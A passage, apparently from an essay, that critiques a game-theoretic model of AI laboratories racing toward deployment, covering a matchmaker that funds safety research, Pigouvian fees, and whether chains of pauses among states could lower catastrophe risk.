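4. As that chance rises, the suicide region shrinks and can eventually disappear.

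How safe deployment must become depends on the share of the prize, S, that goes to whoever comes second. If deployment costs 1, the region closes when the chance of disaster times the cost of disaster is at most S ÷ (1 − 2S).

| Second player's share | Safety needed if a disaster costs 10 | Safety needed if a disaster costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never closes | Never closes |
| 20% | 97% | 99.7% |
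| 40% | 80% | 98% |

In a race where the winner takes everything, the mechanism can narrow the region but can't close it.

Laboratories will use a matchmaker voluntarily if its fee is less than both the gain from cooperating and the cost of arranging the deal themselves. Suppose a deal adds 10 in total, the fee is 4, and the pair would spend 12 on finding each other, drafting contracts and checking compliance alone. Each laboratory gains 3 with the matchmaker and would lose 1 without it. The two might cut out the matchmaker next time and save 2 each, but it would then exclude them from later deals. In this example, the threat of exclusion deters them as long as they think another deal is at least 40 percent likely each time. The threat would weaken near the end of a race, when laboratories expect few further deals.

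The fee is a bigger problem because it can exceed the gain from the deal. Each deal speeds up both laboratories, so Kapelko sets a "Pigouvian" fee, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, equal to the extra expected damage. Suppose a laboratory's value grows 20 percent a year, and two years of safety research give a 50 percent chance of safe deployment. If a disaster would cost as much as one laboratory is worth, the fee is about 87 percent of the gain. If it would cost ten times as much, the fee is nearly nine times the gain and nobody signs. Kapelko assumes that gains comfortably exceed fees, which is hardest to believe for the catastrophes that motivate the model.

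The mechanism also fails if the research it funds makes AI more capable as well as safer. Beyond a certain amount of this leakage into capabilities, more deals make matters worse, and expanding the matchmaker doesn't help.

Some of this applies to states, which also have no authority above them. A trusted broker could make it easier for rivals to verify a deal. Brokering might suit a middle power, and a fee for safety research resembles Gan's matched safety term. But in the model, a deal is good for both sides when both gain, whereas rival governments care about who gains more. Exclusion from future deals is also a weak threat to a state that expects a decisive advantage soon.

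Kapelko's deals make laboratories faster and try to make them safer, so a chain of them would not slow the race. A chain of pauses might, depending on how the danger grows with the number of racers. If four states are racing with a 40 percent risk of catastrophe and each contributes 10 points, the first pair to stop halves the risk, and the second pair can negotiate in a safer world. If one racer is enough to create the full 40 percent, as in Abraham and colleagues' model, the first deal does not reduce the risk until the last state signs, and that state can demand almost any concession in return.
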